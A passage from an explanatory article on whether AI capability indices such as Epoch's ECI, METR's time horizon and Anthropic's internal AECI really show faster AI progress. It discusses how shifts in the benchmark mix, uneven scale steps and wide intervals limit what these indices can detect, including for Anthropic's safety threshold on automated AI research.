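Lewis proposes that some or all of this acceleration comes from changes in the tests. Around the middle of 2024, many new benchmarks appeared that focus on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills in which reasoning models are strongest. Adding such tests to an index gives reasoning more weight, so models that are good at it rise faster than they would have on the old mix of tests.

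In the fitted ECI, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. When Lewis removed the small penalty that holds slopes down, the ratio rose to about 2.

The fit divides each gain in log-odds by the benchmark's slope, so steeper benchmarks distort the scale only if the fit gets the difference in slopes wrong. If the true ratio of slopes is 2 but the fit uses 1.5, recent gains look about a third too large. That would explain only part of a doubling, so the rival account also depends on the shift towards reasoning.

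The other measures fit the account loosely. WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope, so joining old and new tests can't have bent its trend, and the trend shows no bend. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30–40% lower than the others. Lewis sees a somewhat smaller acceleration there than in the ECI, but admits this may be wishful thinking. Epoch instead attributes WeirdML's lack of a bend to its test conditions, which allow models only five attempts and no outside tools, and which developers haven't trained for. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break.

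METR's time horizon may not be independent support for the acceleration, because Lewis finds a join between two kinds of task there too. About a quarter of METR's tasks are short, single software actions, and most of the rest are longer and require many actions in a row. The share of tasks that the best models solve starts to rise faster at around 25%, where they run out of short tasks.

Longer tasks should separate models more sharply. If one model completes a single action 90% of the time and another 95%, they complete a task that needs ten such actions in a row 35% and 60% of the time. The gap grows from 5 percentage points to 25, and in log-odds it becomes about 1.4 times as wide. So a model that improves at a steady rate would seem to speed up once its progress depends on the longer tasks. This would also explain why perfect scores on the short tasks lower Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon,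 since the fit then follows the steeper curve of the long tasks.

Lewis calls this case far from conclusive. Benchmarks may have become better at separating stronger models from weaker ones, and the fit may have accounted for this correctly. Older benchmarks may also have shallow estimated slopes because most of the tested models are recent and score near the maximum on them.

Epoch's and Lewis's accounts are both compatible with faster progress in work that a computer can check. Epoch points out that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked this way and developers can train on the results, and that progress elsewhere may not have sped up. Lewis thinks the index moved towards those same fields. They still disagree about whether faster progress in checkable work should be called faster progress in general capability, which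 depends on how much weight such work deserves.

A fixed set of tasks, covering many subjects and a wide enough range of difficulty to separate the models of 2023 from those of 2026, would be a better test than refitting the same data, which won't settle the question. Epoch says the shortage of such benchmarks is the main limit on its analysis.

### Anthropic's internal index

The dispute matters in practice because at least one developer uses the scale in its safety decisions. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to cross it is for AI doing the research to roughly double the pace of progress. The concern is a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next.

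To watch for this, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and safety. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and tests connect the internal results with the public ones, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

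Anthropic measures acceleration as a ratio of slopes. It takes its record-setting models, fits one straight line up to a chosen model and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It uses the index mainly to rule out an AI-driven speedup, since AI can't be speeding up progress if overall progress hasn't sped up. If progress has sped up, the cause still has to be found.

For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models marked the break. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page that lists the slopes from the system card's chart, the highest ratio comes from a break at Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two months earlier.

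Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of its benchmarks are also too easy for the model, which widens the margin of error. It nevertheless accepted that the trend had bent upwards, and gave four reasons for concluding that AI hadn't caused a doubling:

- Interviews with the staff involved traced the gains to human research, though Anthropic can't publish the details.
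- The trend up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview itself.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic thinks that doubling the pace of progress would take an increase roughly ten times larger, partly because research also needs computing power.
- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions shrank on closer inspection.

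Unlike these reasons, the slope ratio depends on equal steps. Changing the scale's zero or unit doesn't affect the ratio, but stretching one part of the scale does. Suppose progress is steady but steps at the top of the scale are 1.5 times too large. The ratio would be 1.5, a false alarm that an investigation could correct. Now suppose the rate of progress doubles but steps at the top are 40% too small. The ratio would be 1.2, and Anthropic might see no reason to investigate. The second error is much worse for a measure meant to rule out danger.

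Later results show how little the index can detect over a few months. The figures come from the Claude Opus 5 system card, in which Anthropic compares that model with Mythos 5, and from the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card.

| Model | AECI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 |

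The public ECI rises 14 points a year, so three months of progress at that pace would add 3.5 points. The intervals are 8 to 11 points wide, so these scores are compatible with no progress, ordinary progress or considerably faster progress. Anthropic also refits the whole index for each report, which shifts the older scores slightly. Anthropic judges the newest models to be above the old trend but on roughly the same path as Mythos Preview, with no further acceleration.

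Anthropic gives more weight to its staff's experience that the models are not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. But there are now fewer other measures to use alongside the index. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that its most concrete research tasks no longer separate strong models, and that it skipped the automated ones for this model. It is also less confident than in earlier reports that the risk is low, partly because of "early signs of potential acceleration".

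*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside article about Mythos Preview, draws a firmer conclusion from the same scale by converting the model's jump into months of normal progress. That conversion works only if a point near the top of the scale represents the same gain in ability as a point lower down. The article acknowledges that Anthropic may train more heavily for its internal benchmarks. It also mentions that the jump looked less impressive when Ramez Naam tried to convert the score to the public scale.

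### What can be said without equal steps

People can often roughly compare differences without a scale. Most would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, Lewis accepts that ability is closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power. So a large gap on the index, such as the 36 points between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, almost certainly reflects a larger difference in ability than a 5-point gap. These rough comparisons are much less precise than the claim that one slope is 1.95 times another.

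Agreement between measures is weaker evidence of faster gains in ability than it might seem, because the same change in the tests could make the ECI, the horizon and the mathematics scores all rise faster.

Temperature is the most hopeful precedent. Early thermometers had the same faults as benchmarks. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures that people wanted to measure, and the two liquids expand unevenly, so their scales disagreed. In *Inventing Temperature*, Hasok Chang describes how scientists reached a real temperature scale by alternately improving their instruments and their theory.

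AI researchers attempting the same thing have some advantages over psychologists. Models don't get tired, and researchers can reset them or remove parts of them to see what changes. The laws that connect training compute to prediction error are also fairly regular.

Thermometer liquids all expanded almost linearly with temperature and gave only slightly different readings, while measures of AI differ in their basic shape, since steady growth on the ECI is exponential growth in METR's time horizon, which is measured in hours. Thermometer makers also had the freezing and boiling points of water, and AI has few comparable fixed points. People don't agree on which AI systems are much better than others in the way they agreed on what was hot.

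### Money instead of ability

Lewis regards economic measures as the least bad option. The price customers will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, though not how much ability it adds. A doubling of unemployment obviously matters, but it is unclear how much anyone should care about an ECI of 300. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends data on usage, economic impact and willingness to pay, and suggests comparing samples of two models' work side by side to show how much models have improved.

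These measures also disagree with each other. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially, while effects on employment remain hard to see. Over 2025 and 2026, METR's time horizon rose from about one hour to about five, and its studies found software engineers anywhere from 20% slower to 20% faster with AI, with many caveats. Some engineers told Lewis that they no longer write code by hand, a change that hardly shows in the horizon curve.

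Economic figures also arrive late, which makes them a poor warning system. A company that wants to know whether its next model will speed up research can't wait for the productivity statistics. For questions like that, Lewis suggests replacing "how capable is AI?" with a narrower question. Someone who asks whether AI is a serious cybersecurity risk can look at security incidents, insurance premiums, newly reported software flaws and tests of hacking skill, none of which requires a unit of general ability.
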